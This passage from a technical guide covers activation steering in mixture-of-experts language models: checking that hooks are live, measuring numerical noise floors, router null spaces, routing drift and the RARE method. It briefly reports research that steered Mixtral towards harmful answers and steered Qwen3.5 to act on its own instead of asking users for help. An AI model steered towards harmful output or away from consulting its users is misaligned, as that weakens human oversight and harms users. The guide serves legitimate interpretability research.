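Every run processes the same tokens. If each run generated its own text, the texts would soon differ, and comparing their logits would no longer show what the edit did. The code also applies each edit in one pass at a time. This is because an edit to the prompt changes the keys and values stored for it, and these affect later passes even if the hook is dead by then.

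The following log uses invented numbers. The model has 48 MoE layers and runs on a GPU with the `grouped_mm` backend. The experimenter has replaced the `grouped_mm` function with a version that counts its calls and can zero the experts' summed output at layer 20. The last three columns show the largest change in any logit.

```
ILLUSTRATION, NOT A MEASUREMENT
pass        rows   calls    unchanged   zeros in      zeros in this
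                            activation  every pass    pass only
1  prompt    100   48/48      0.00        7.42           7.42
2  decode      1    0/48      0.00        1.63           0.00
3  decode      1    0/48      0.00        1.58           0.00
4  decode      1    0/48      0.00        1.71           0.00
```

The hook works on the prompt. After that the model switches to `batched_mm`, as described in the previous section, and the replaced function no longer runs. The unchanged activation still gives a perfect score in all four passes. Zeroing in every pass still moves the logits by about 1.6 during decoding, which makes the hook look live, but that change comes entirely from the stored keys and values. Only the call count and the last column show the failure. Setting the backend to `batched_mm` and replacing that function instead should give 48 calls and a non-zero last column in every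 pass.

The test for a batch is similar. If all eight slots hold the same prompt, the edit should change each copy by about the same amount, but a hook that edits `output[0]` changes only the first copy.

### Recomputing the routing and the output

To recompute the routed set, a script multiplies the logged router input by the router's weights, adds any biases and picks the top k. It should use the same number format as the model. A few mismatches with the log are normal where two experts are almost tied, but even one where the routing margin is large means something is wrong. This check doesn't apply to the hash-routed layers of DeepSeek-V4, which don't select experts by score.

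When the rebuilt block output is wrong, the pattern of the error often shows why. If the model rescales its gate weights to sum to one and the script doesn't, the routed part comes out too small by the same factor in every coordinate. In the toy layer from the first section, the unrescaled weights sum to 0.69, so the routed part would be 31% too small. If the error equals the shared expert's output, the script has left that expert out.

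The rebuilt output won't always match to the last bit, because the order in which the code adds the experts' outputs affects the rounding. This matters if the rebuilt output goes back into the model. Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, tested this in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the outputs of six routed experts can be added in 720 orders. At one position in layer 5, Zhu changed only the order of addition, keeping the experts, gate weights and expert outputs fixed. The 720 orders led to 10 different continuations of the text under one rounding scheme and 11 under another. Zhu also changed the order in every MoE layer, comparing four schemes over 192 runs each. The routing changed in every run under three of the schemes, and nothing changed under the one that reproduced the model's own arithmetic.

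These experiments ran on a CPU with orders of addition that Zhu chose, so they show what can happen, not how often. But patching a model to give each expert its own module can also change the order of addition. The baseline should then be the unedited patched model, not the original model.

### Why two correct runs can differ

The difference between two correct, unedited runs is the noise floor, and an effect has to exceed it to be meaningful. The runs differ because computers round after each addition, and different GPU routines add the same numbers in different orders. In a dense model, the resulting differences usually stay small, but in an MoE model they can make the router pick a different expert when two experts' scores are nearly tied.

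How close two logits must be to count as a near tie depends on the number format and the size of the logits. Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, note that neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2 but 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. The toy layer's logits of 1.5 and 1.4 are therefore about 13 steps apart. Logits of 20.05 and 19.95 have the same margin of 0.1, but both would round to 20, leaving the experts exactly tied. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that narrow margins are common, with median routing margins of 0.047 to 0.078 and 62–79% of decisions within 0.1.

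The same paper measured the effect of these swaps by compressing models with and without frozen routing. Routing accounted for 7–15% of the changed token choices at 4 bits, but 48–66% at 8 bits, where the numerical error is smaller. Some of the 8-bit share may come from exact ties, because the router ran in bf16. Still, the results suggest that routing accounts for a larger share of the changes when the numerical error is small, as it is with rounding.

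TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that, for Mixtral in half precision, the absolute error of the logits relative to the default model has a standard deviation of about 0.002. It attributes the higher-than-normal variance to top-k selection and suggests using a more precise number format or skipping weight preprocessing. Loading the model through TransformerBridge without compatibility mode, or through `from_pretrained_no_processing` on the older path, skips the preprocessing.

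Higher precision helps only if both runs use it. Fuadi and colleagues ran OLMoE on an NVIDIA and an AMD GPU. With bf16 on both, the two runs matched on all eight first-layer experts at 99.5% of positions, and 34% of the 1,024-token responses were identical. Switching only the AMD side to 32-bit arithmetic cut first-layer agreement to 92.9%. With 32 bits on both sides, 98.4% of responses were identical. So if the edited model runs in 32 bits, the baseline should be rerun in 32 bits too.

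### How often correct runs choose different experts

The best measurements come from reinforcement learning, which usually involves two programs. The inference engine generates text quickly, and the training engine processes the same text again to compute the weight updates. Both load the same weights but use different GPU routines.

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the engines SGLang and Megatron on responses to 2,048 maths problems. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared Transformers with vLLM at 6,000 positions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), also in the table, compared a bf16 model to a copy with 4-bit weights, which is a much larger change than rounding.

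| Runs compared | Model | Disagreement about experts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang and Megatron | Qwen3-30B-A3B | About 10% of routing decisions; 94% of tokens in at least one layer | Ma and colleagues |
| Transformers and vLLM | Qwen1.5-MoE | 3.69 of 24 layers per token on average; 92% of tokens in at least one layer | Yu, Zhao and colleagues |
| NVIDIA and AMD GPUs | OLMoE | 0.5% of positions in the first layer, 15–18% in the last three | Fuadi and colleagues |
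| bf16 and 4-bit weights | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Top expert in 31% of cases, top-eight set in 87% | *What Broke & Why* |

The router in the 4-bit copy kept its original weights, but the routing still changed because of errors in the activations that reached it. Keeping the router at higher precision therefore helps somewhat but doesn't prevent all routing changes. *FP8-RL* (2026) found a smaller mismatch between engines with the router in bf16 than in 8 bits, and little further gain from 32 bits.

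Near-ties explain where the disagreement starts, but they don't explain all of it. In the first layer of OLMoE, 65% of the disagreements fell at positions where the margin was at most one bf16 step, although only 2.8% of all positions were that close. In later layers the inputs also differ, partly because earlier layers used different experts. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern between training runs that differed only numerically. The first decisions to change were almost exactly those with the smallest margins, and the changes later spread to decisions with large margins.

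When engines choose different experts, their outputs also differ more. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that log-probabilities differed between engines with a standard deviation of 0.336 in Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with 0.079 in a dense model from the same family. Differences above 0.5 made up 9.87% of the MoE values and 0.003% of the dense ones. Routing at the current token explains only part of this, because the standard deviation was still 0.240 where the engines agreed on the experts at all 24 layers. Different routing at earlier tokens may explain some of the remaining difference, but the researchers couldn't isolate its effect.

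Ma and colleagues tested the role of routing more directly with a method called Rollout Routing Replay. It records which experts the inference engine selects and reuses those selections in the training engine, which still computes its own gate weights. Replay reduced the divergence between the engines' token probabilities from 0.00154 to 0.00075, compared with 0.00064 for a dense Qwen3-8B. This removed about 88% of the MoE model's excess divergence over the dense model, though the two models also differ in size. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a reinforcement learning system, includes the same kind of replay.

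The Mixtral figure of 0.002 is less than a hundredth of the 0.336 between Transformers and vLLM. The models and measures differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason not to borrow a noise floor from someone else's setup. Batch size alone can change it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small dense model's outputs on single sequences and on batches of 32. The most likely token changed at 320 of 32,640 positions in bf16 and at none in 32-bit precision. The noise also disappeared at some shapes. With 384-token sequences, over half the positions showed some numerical change at batch sizes 8 and 16 but none did at 32, so measuring the floor only at 32 would have given zero.

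It's less clear whether batching disturbs MoE models more than dense ones. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt in five batch settings and at first got four different completions from Qwen3-30B-A3B and two from the dense Qwen3-8B. In five repeats of the sweep, the counts fell to two and one respectively, and a dense Qwen3-14B also gave two. gpt-oss-20b averaged 3.8 different completions. The models differ in more than architecture, so this is weak evidence that MoE models are more sensitive.

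The simplest way to lower the noise floor is to run the edited and unedited models on the same machine, with the same backend, batch and tokens. Fuadi and colleagues got identical logits when they repeated runs this way. If the conditions have to vary, for example on a shared server, the experimenter can measure the floor by running the unedited model under the same variation. Matching text isn't enough to show that two runs are the same. Zhu found runs that produced the same tokens for a while from different internal states and then diverged. Comparing logits and routed sets catches the difference earlier.

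### Telling a dead hook from a live hook with no effect

When an edit doesn't change the model's behaviour, the logits can help show whether the hook is live, provided that repeated unedited runs give identical logits. A live hook almost always changes some logits slightly, even if the text stays the same, while a dead hook changes none. If the logits are unchanged, the next test is to zero the activation at the same site, in the same passes and on the same backend. If that has no effect either, the hook is almost certainly dead or its output goes unused.

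If zeroing changes the logits but the real edit leaves them all unchanged, the edit probably isn't changing the activation. The strength may be zero, the mask may select no tokens, or the edit may be so small that rounding removes it. For example, if a coordinate of the residual stream is 20, adding 0.05 in bf16 gives 20 again, because the next number up is 20.125. Comparing the activation before and after the edit shows how much of the vector was added.

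If the logits change but the behaviour doesn't, the hook is live, and the next step is to estimate how large an effect the experiment could have missed. An average can hide individual changes that offset each other. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested an 8-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter decision model and found no clear change in accuracy (−0.11 points, with a confidence interval that included zero). Yet 520 individual decisions changed: 241 got worse, 208 got better and 71 went from one wrong answer to another. Changing only the inference engine flipped about 155 decisions, so the effect of the 8-bit version was well above the noise floor.

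A report of a null result should therefore include:

- the exact hook site, library version, experts backend, number format, batch size and sequence length, and whether compilation was on;
- the number of hook calls and edited tokens, with prompt and generated tokens counted separately;
- the size of the edit as read back from the model, relative to the size of the activation;
- the effect of zeroing the same site, as proof that the hook was live;
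- the noise floor, measured between unedited runs with the same metric as the effect;
- the number of individual outcomes that changed in each direction, not just the average;
- the share of routing decisions that changed, since an edit can move tokens to other experts without a visible change in the text;
- the largest effect that the data can't rule out.

The upper bound on how often an edit changes the outcome is often higher than people expect. If the edit changes the outcome for none of 200 independent prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

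## How far an edit to the residual stream moves the routing

Suppose an edit adds a vector $\delta$ to the router's input $u$. The router is a matrix, so the logits change by $W\delta$, and expert $i$'s logit changes by $w_i \cdot \delta$, where $w_i$ is that expert's row of $W$. An unselected expert $j$ overtakes a selected expert $i$ when the edit raises $j$'s logit over $i$'s by more than the gap between them:

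$$(w_j - w_i)\cdot\delta > z_i - z_j$$

The routed set changes if this holds for at least one such pair. Otherwise it stays the same.

The toy layer from the first section has logits of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.2. An edit that raises only expert 3's logit, to 1.49, changes neither the routed set nor the gate weights. If the edit raises that logit to 1.6 instead, expert 3 replaces expert 2 and gets a gate weight of 0.40, and the layer's output jumps.

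For a steering vector, $\delta = \alpha v$, and the condition gives the strength at which each pair of experts trades places:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{(w_j - w_i)\cdot v}$$

If each unit of $\alpha$ raises expert 3's logit by 0.05, the swap happens at $\alpha = 2$. A token's routed set first changes at the smallest positive $\alpha_{ij}$, so an experimenter can predict the swaps at the edited layer from one unedited run. At very high strengths, the vector dominates the router's input, and every steered token goes to the same $k$ experts, the ones with the largest $w_i \cdot v$.

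The routing margin gives a simpler but more conservative test. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the routed set can't change if every logit moves by less than half the margin. A selected expert's logit then falls by less than half the margin and an unselected expert's rises by less than half, so the two can't meet. In the toy layer, half the margin is 0.05. *ReMoE* (2026) proves the same result for routing probabilities, and half the toy layer's margin in probabilities is about 0.012.

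Many tokens have margins this narrow, as the previous section showed, but you can't tell from the margin which directions are risky. The shortest edit that swaps experts $i$ and $j$ has length $(z_i - z_j)/\lVert w_j - w_i\rVert$, so two experts with similar rows can have nearly equal logits and still be hard to swap. For example, closing a logit gap of 0.1 takes an edit of length 0.2 if the experts' rows differ by a vector of length 0.5, while closing a gap of 0.6 takes an edit of only 0.15 if they differ by a vector of length 4.

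### The router null space

Some edits leave every logit unchanged because $W\delta = 0$. These directions make up the router null space. To find the part of an edit that lies in it, the experimenter computes an orthonormal basis $Q$ for the space spanned by the router's rows, for example with a singular value decomposition, and splits the edit in two:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{vis}} = QQ^\top\delta, \qquad \delta_{\mathrm{blind}} = (I - QQ^\top)\,\delta$$

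Every row of $W$ lies in the span of $Q$, and $\delta_{\mathrm{blind}}$ is perpendicular to that span, so $W\delta_{\mathrm{blind}} = 0$. Suppose a router's rows are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The router-visible part of the edit (0.3, 0.1, 2) is (0.3, 0.1, 0), which raises the two logits by 0.3 and 0.4. The router-blind part, (0, 0, 2), is several times longer but doesn't change the logits.

The space of directions that affect the routing is slightly smaller still, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the top-$k$ selection nor a softmax. Labzin and colleagues therefore subtract the router's average row from each of its rows, which leaves at most $E - 1$ independent directions for $E$ experts. All four models they tested had exactly $E - 1$, from 15 for 16 experts to 63 for 64. DeepSeek-V4 is an exception because it doesn't use a softmax, so adding the same number to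 every logit keeps the order of the scores but slightly changes the gate weights.

The part of the residual stream visible to the router is a small fraction of the whole. The table counts one direction per expert, which is the upper limit. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) gives the widths of the first three models.

| Model | Width of the stream | Experts per layer | Visible share of dimensions | Visible share of a random vector's length |
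|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 6.3% | about 25% |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% | about 18% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 1.1% | about 11% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4,096 | 8 | 0.2% | about 4% |

The last column is much larger than the one before it because a random vector spreads its squared length evenly over the dimensions. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router reads 128 of 2,048 dimensions, so the part of the vector it reads has a sixteenth of the squared length, or a quarter of the length. Even an edit unrelated to routing therefore reaches the router.

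### What normalisation adds

So far $\delta$ has been an edit to the router's input. Steering hooks usually edit the residual stream $x$, and the model normalises $x$ before the router. Ye and colleagues' equations omit this step and multiply the router matrix directly by the hidden state. With normalisation, the logits are

$$z = \frac{W D x}{\rho(x)}$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the root-mean-square size of $x$ and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the learned scale of each coordinate.

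The relevant null space is that of $WD$, the router matrix with each column multiplied by its learned scale, not that of $W$. For a router row (1, 1), the edit (1, −1) appears to leave the logit unchanged because the two products cancel. But if the learned scales are 2 and 1, the router receives a multiple of (2, −1) and the logit changes. The experimenter should therefore compute $Q$ from $WD$ before editing $x$.

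Even an edit with $WD\delta = 0$ still changes the size of the vector. The numerator stays the same but the denominator doesn't, so every logit is multiplied by the same factor:

$$z' = c\,z, \qquad c = \frac{\rho(x)}{\rho(x+\delta)}$$

If $\delta$ is perpendicular to $x$ and has $r$ times its length, then $c = 1/\sqrt{1 + r^2}$. An edit a tenth as long as the activation shrinks the logits by 0.5%, and one of equal length shrinks them by 29%. Because $c$ is positive, the order of the experts can't change without a bias. The gate weights become more even when $c$ is below 1, as in the first section's example of halved logits, and less even when $c$ is above 1. The margin also scales by $c$.

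With a router bias $b$, the factor applies only to the part of each logit that comes from the activation:

$$z' = c\,(z - b) + b$$

A router bias can change which experts are selected when an edit shrinks the rest of each logit. Suppose that in the toy layer, 0.4 of expert 3's logit of 1.4 is bias, and the other experts have none. A perpendicular edit three quarters as long as the activation shrinks the non-bias part of each logit to 80% of its original value. Expert 2's logit then falls to 1.2, and so does expert 3's, because 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.2. Any further shrinkage puts expert 3 in the routed set, even though the edit has zero dot product with the router weights. A bias used only for selection, like DeepSeek's load-balancing bias, can have the same effect.

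Rescaling the edited vector to its original length doesn't help, because normalisation cancels the rescaling. What works is to rescale only the blind part. The experimenter splits $x$ into $x_{\mathrm{vis}}$ and $x_{\mathrm{blind}}$, using the row space of $WD$, and replaces it with

$$x' = x_{\mathrm{vis}} + \lVert x_{\mathrm{blind}}\rVert\,\frac{x_{\mathrm{blind}} + \delta_{\mathrm{blind}}}{\lVert x_{\mathrm{blind}} + \delta_{\mathrm{blind}}\rVert}$$

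The visible part and the total length then both stay the same, so the logits do too, apart from rounding. However, the existing content of the blind part shrinks or grows a little.

The position of the normalisation depends on the model, so it's worth reading the code. vLLM's Mixtral code applies root-mean-square normalisation just before the MoE block, and the EasyDeL library documents the same order for its own version of Qwen3-MoE. The gpt-oss code on Hugging Face also normalises there, and its router has a bias, so the selection can change in the way just described. Gemma 4 has a further normalisation after the experts, which is applied to the weighted sum of their outputs, according to *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Changing the gate weights in Gemma 4 mainly affects the direction of what the routed experts add, and affects its size much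 less.

### Why a behavioural direction can fall on the visible part

A steering vector probably has more router-visible length than the table suggests, because it isn't a random direction. Ye and colleagues found that residual-stream coordinates that are larger on average tend to be multiplied by router weights that are also larger on average. The correlation averaged about 0.6 over six models, though it ranged from 0.11 to 0.87 between layers. Large coordinates therefore tend to matter most for routing. A classifier that used only the largest 2% of coordinates predicted the top expert with 38–78% accuracy, compared with 1–4% for a random 2%. A steering vector computed as the difference between two average activations will often be largest in those same coordinates, because they vary over a wider range.

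The examples used to build the vector can also add to the problem. Zhang and colleagues built their harmfulness vectors from 200 harmful instructions and 200 ordinary ones taken from different datasets. The two sets differ in topic as well as harmfulness, and they found that routing depends more on topic. When they rewrote harmful requests as benign ones on the same topic, the routing distributions differed by 0.10 on the Jensen–Shannon scale defined below, compared with 0.24 for random pairs of harmful requests. A vector built from unmatched examples probably includes some of the topic difference and so has a larger visible part. Matching the examples by topic should reduce this.

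An experimenter can check a particular vector by computing $\lVert\delta_{\mathrm{vis}}\rVert / \lVert\delta\rVert$ and comparing it with the value for a random vector in the last column of the table. A ratio well above that value means that more of the vector lies in directions visible to the router than chance would explain. The swap condition is still needed, because a router responds more strongly to some visible directions than to others.

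### How the change spreads

Zhang and colleagues steered Mixtral towards harmful answers and measured routing drift at each layer as the cosine distance between the router logits of the edited and unedited runs. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two logit vectors. They repeated the measurement with RARE, their method for keeping edits from affecting the router.

| Layer | Ordinary steering | With RARE |
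|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.038 | 0.000000003 |
| 21 | 0.059 | 0.0003 |
| 25 | 0.112 | 0.004 |
| 27 | 0.119 | 0.0000004 |
| 30 | 0.084 | 0.0000005 |
| 32 | 0.096 | 0.0000005 |

With ordinary steering, the distance was about 0.001 (roughly 3°) in the early layers, reached roughly 16° at layer 17, peaked at 0.119 (roughly 28°) at layer 27, and then stayed a little lower. The researchers attribute the rise to edits that propagate and grow through later layers. But they steered 20 of the 32 layers, so some of the rise must come from edits added along the way, and the measurement doesn't separate the two effects. They also didn't test a random vector of the same length, so it's unclear how much an edit of that size would move the routing regardless of its direction. They don't report how many tokens changed experts in this run.

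An edit is likely to spread, though, because the residual stream carries $\delta$ forward and each later layer's router has its own null space. Ye and colleagues found that the part of the stream visible to the router changes considerably from one layer to the next. In their probes, the part invisible to the current router best predicted the next layer's top expert, with about 65–75% accuracy, compared with about 35% for the visible part. Hiding an edit from one router can therefore put it in a part of the stream that affects the next router.

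It may be impossible to make an edit that affects none of the later routers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16 routers have 2,048 rows in total, enough to span the whole residual stream if the rows are linearly independent. Mixtral's 32 routers have only 256 rows in total, so at least 3,840 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions are orthogonal to all of them. Even an edit confined to those dimensions can change the routing, because the experts at the edited layer process the edited vector and their output can affect the next router.

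Attention spreads the edit to later tokens. Suppose the experimenter edits token 50 of a 100-token prompt just before the MoE block of layer 20 in a 48-layer model. At that layer, only the routing of token 50 can change. From layer 21 onwards, tokens 51 to 100 can attend to the changed keys and values of token 50, so their routing can change too. The edit can therefore affect one routing decision at layer 20 and 51 (tokens 50 to 100) at each of the 28 layers after it, or 1 + 28 × 51 = 1,429 in total. Generated tokens add to that count because they attend to the same stored keys and values.

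Xu and colleagues show how often one change of experts leads to others. At the last token of multiple-choice questions, they replaced one active expert at each of two or three layers and let later layers route freely. At least one later layer chose different experts in 91.5% of cases in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 83.5% in Gemma 4 26B-A4B. On average, the choice changed at 3.2 layers in Qwen and 2.3 in Gemma, out of at most ten that could change. These edits were forced replacements rather than steering vectors, and at the last token they could not spread to other tokens.

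The researchers also ran the same replacements with the later routed sets held at their original experts. The mean effect on the answer score, which is the gap between two answers' logits, kept over 90% of its size, but the effects of individual replacements changed much more. In Qwen3.6, the effect of a replacement differed by 0.058 on average between the two conditions, more than half the mean effect of 0.108. In Gemma 4, the average difference was 0.123, against a mean effect of 0.401.

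These swaps also limit how well gradients can predict an edit's effect, because a gradient describes the smooth change between swaps and misses the jump at each one. In Qwen3.6, holding the later experts fixed reduced the error of a five-step gradient-based estimate from 0.055 to 0.0002. With free routing, using 20 steps instead of five left the error almost unchanged on a matched set of cases, even though the method recomputed the routing at every step.

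### What to log

Routing drift has to be measured in several ways, because an edit can change the router logits a lot without changing which experts are selected, or change the selection while barely changing the logits. Each measure below compares the edited and unedited runs on the same text, for one token at one layer.

- **Logit distance** is the largest change in any logit after subtracting the mean logit in each run. Subtracting the mean removes common shifts.
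- **Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares the softmax probabilities over all experts, $p$ and $p'$. With $m = (p + p')/2$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p'_i \ln\frac{p'_i}{m_i}$$

- **Overlap** is the number of experts that are in both routed sets, divided by $k$.
- **Gate-weight change** is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |g'_i - g_i|$, with a weight of zero for experts that don't run. If the gate weights sum to one, this is the share of weight that moved to other experts.
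- **Routing margin** shows how close the token is to a swap, before and after the edit.

The next table shows them for three edits of the toy layer, along with the cosine distance that Zhang and colleagues used. A router-blind edit halves all the logits if it doubles the size of the activation.

| Measure | Expert 3's logit up by 0.2 | All logits halved | All logits up by 1 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
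| Cosine distance | 0.002 | 0 | 0.019 | Uniform rescaling |
| Logit distance | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0 | Whether the change was near the selection cutoff |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0 | Swaps between experts with similar probabilities |
| Overlap | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Changes in gate weights, and the weight of the swapped expert |
| Gate-weight change | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0 | Whether the swapped experts compute similar things |
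| Margin after the edit (0.10 before) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Whether the experts changed |

Only the edit in the first column changes which experts run, yet the cosine distance for the harmless common shift is about ten times larger than for that edit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is highest when the logits are halved, which leaves the selected experts unchanged. The divergence can be even less informative in models with many experts, because most of the probability may belong to experts that don't run.

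How a measure is computed also matters when comparing papers. With natural logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed 0.693. Zhang and colleagues report a value of 0.7072, so they probably used base-2 logarithms, for which the maximum is 1. To measure overlap, they combined the routing weights of all the tokens before taking the top eight experts, so two tokens could swap experts without changing the result. They also used eight experts for every model, including gpt-oss-20b, which runs only four per token. Their overlap of 7.92 out of 8 between refusals and compliant answers in that model therefore doesn't show that individual tokens kept the same experts.

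The experimenter can measure the effect of a routing change at a layer by computing the layer's output twice from the same edited input, once with the original routed set and gate weights and once with the new ones, and taking the difference. This requires running experts that the model didn't select, but it distinguishes a swap between near-identical experts from one that replaces a large part of the computation.

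It helps to separate the results by layer, and edited tokens from later ones, because an average over the whole prompt can hide a large change at one token. Each measure also needs its own noise floor, as described in the previous section.

### Comparing with a random vector of the same length

Almost any large edit changes some routing decisions. To test whether a steering vector changes routing more than its size would explain, an experimenter can compare it with random vectors scaled to the same length and added at the same layers and token positions. If the steering vector affects routing no differently from a random one, it has a 1 in 20 chance of changing routing more than all of 19 random vectors.

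Athmaram and colleagues used a similar control when they edited the router logits directly. They compared the expert path for religion with 30 random paths that received the same bias. The religion path raised the probability of religion words more than any of the random paths did, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the routing.

A random vector used as a control for a residual-stream edit should at least have the same length as the steering vector. But a random vector spreads evenly over all coordinates, while real activations are concentrated in a few large ones, which also tend to have large router weights. A steering vector could therefore cause more routing drift than a random one simply because it resembles an activation. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels of the examples used to build the steering vector, compute the difference between the two shuffled groups,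 and scale it to the same length. This vector has a realistic mix of coordinates but no systematic connection to the behaviour.

Adding $\delta_{\mathrm{vis}}$ and $\delta_{\mathrm{blind}}$ in separate runs helps locate the cause of a routing change. If the blind part alone changes the routed set at the edited layer, the cause is a router bias, a near-tie affected by rounding, or a null space computed without the learned scales. If the blind part changes the routing only at later layers, the edit has spread in the ways described above, and projecting it at one layer won't prevent that.

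## Steering through the residual stream

An experimenter who adds a steering vector to an MoE model can let the routing change, reuse the routing from an unedited run, or add only the part of the vector that does not affect the routing.

The choice also affects what the experts receive. Suppose the previous section's small router, with rows (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), is used with the steering vector (0.3, 0.1, 2). Under free routing, the experts receive the whole vector and the logits rise by 0.3 and 0.4. Under fixed routing, the experts also receive the whole vector, but the change in the logits has no effect. With a router-blind edit, the logits stay the same and the experts receive only (0, 0, 2).

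| Treatment | Where it acts | Extra cost during generation | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free routing | The residual stream at the edited layer | Almost none | Which experts run, at that layer and later |
| Fixed routing | The same, plus the router's output at every later MoE layer | An unedited run over the same text | Whether the recorded experts suit the edited activations |
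| Router-blind edit | The vector, before the hook adds it | Almost none | Routing at later layers |
| Router-blind edit with later correction | The vector, plus the router's input at chosen later layers | An unedited run over the same text | Routing at uncorrected layers, and how much of the edit the correction removes |

Steering can work well with free routing. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B towards acting on its own instead of asking the user for help, by adding one vector at layer 22 of 40 without controlling the routing. Over 50 agent scenarios at strength 2, questions to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. Above strength 5, the model stopped making tool calls. Vectors for two of the four other traits failed to redirect the model's behaviour at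 any strength. Routing drift may have contributed to the loss of tool calls or to these failures, but testing this would require a run with fixed routing.

### Where to add the vector

Most steering code adds the vector to the output of a decoder layer. The residual stream then passes through the next layer's attention block before it reaches that layer's router, so the router receives both the vector and any change the vector caused in the attention output. Projecting the vector against that router removes only the vector's direct contribution and leaves the change in the attention output.

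The projection is exact only if the vector is added between the attention block and the MoE block of the same layer. Adding it to the attention block's output avoids the problem with `post_attention_layernorm` hooks described earlier. Qwen3-MoE adds that output directly to the residual stream, so the result is the same as editing the stream itself. Normalisation still follows, so the relevant null space is that of $WD$, and the edit needs the length adjustment from the previous section.

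Another option is to edit the router's input $u$, which the experts also read. The null space is then that of $W$, because the edit comes after normalisation. But the vector reaches later layers only through the experts' outputs, so this intervention differs from ordinary steering and will have a different best strength.

Any of these sites works with either free or fixed routing. With fixed routing, router hooks should cover every MoE layer from the edit onwards, because the edit also affects the layers after it.

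### Keeping a clean reference while the model writes

Fixed routing takes little compute when the text is known in advance, for example when the experimenter compares the probabilities of two given answers. The experimenter records the routed sets and gate weights in one unedited pass and reuses them in the edited pass.

Generation is harder because the edited model soon generates different words. Suppose the unedited model's twelfth word is "not" and the edited model's is "Paris". Replaying the recording by position would send "Paris" to the experts chosen for "not". The unedited model therefore has to be run on the edited model's text as the edited model generates it.

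A batch of two sequences can compute the unsteered routing and apply it to the steered sequence in the same forward pass. Both sequences start with the same prompt, the steering hook edits only the second, and both receive the token that the second one produces. At each MoE layer, a hook on the router copies the gate weights and expert indices from the first sequence to the second. With a 100-token prompt in Transformers 5, the hook copies rows 0–99 to rows 100–199 in the first pass, and row 0 to row 1 in each later pass. This takes up to twice the computation and twice the memory for stored keys and values.

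Saving the routing also takes memory. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, storing eight expert numbers at each of 48 layers as 32-bit integers takes 1,536 bytes per token. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, estimates 13.5 GiB for a batch of 512 responses at the maximum length of 18,432 tokens. Using one byte per expert number, which is enough for 128 experts, cuts this to a quarter. According to RadixArk, SGLang can return the expert numbers along with the generated text. Its recording has one row fewer than there are tokens, presumably because the model never processes the last token it generates. Fixed routing also needs the gate weights, which this recording doesn't include.

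Steering only the prompt takes less compute, because the unedited run then has to cover only the prompt. It may also weaken the effect. In Yap's experiment, the standardised effect on tool calls at strength 2 was 1.01 when the hook edited every token and 0.61 when it edited only the prompt. Editing only the generated tokens had no detectable effect. Three quarters of that model's layers use a recurrent mechanism instead of standard attention, so other models may behave differently. Even with the prompt's routing fixed, the generated tokens attend to edited keys and values, so their routing can still change.

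### How RARE works

RARE, published in August 2026, is the most developed of the router-blind methods. Zhang and colleagues build it in five steps.

The method starts from two sets of examples, one showing the wanted behaviour and one showing its opposite. For truthfulness, the researchers took 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and paired each with its best answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one. For factual editing, they wrote five versions of each statement and completed each version once with the old object and once with the new one. They then recorded the router's input at every layer.

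Next, RARE chooses the layers to edit by averaging the recorded states of each set and taking the layers where the two averages have the lowest cosine similarity, since the behaviours are easiest to tell apart there. It separately ranks layers by how much the router logits differ to choose which ones to protect from drift.

| Model | Layers | Edited | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 16 | 18 |
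| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 20 | 22 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Phi-mini-MoE | 32 | 20 | 22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 30 | 37 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 20 | 20 |

An estimator then turns the two sets of states into one vector per layer. The researchers compared five:

- MeanDiff is the difference between the two averages, $\Delta\mu = \mu^+ - \mu^-$.
- Probe trains a linear classifier to separate the sets and moves perpendicular to its boundary.
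- LowRank keeps only the part of $\Delta\mu$ that lies along the main directions in which the states vary.
- LDA (linear discriminant analysis) divides out the variation within each set, so directions in which similar examples differ a lot count for less.
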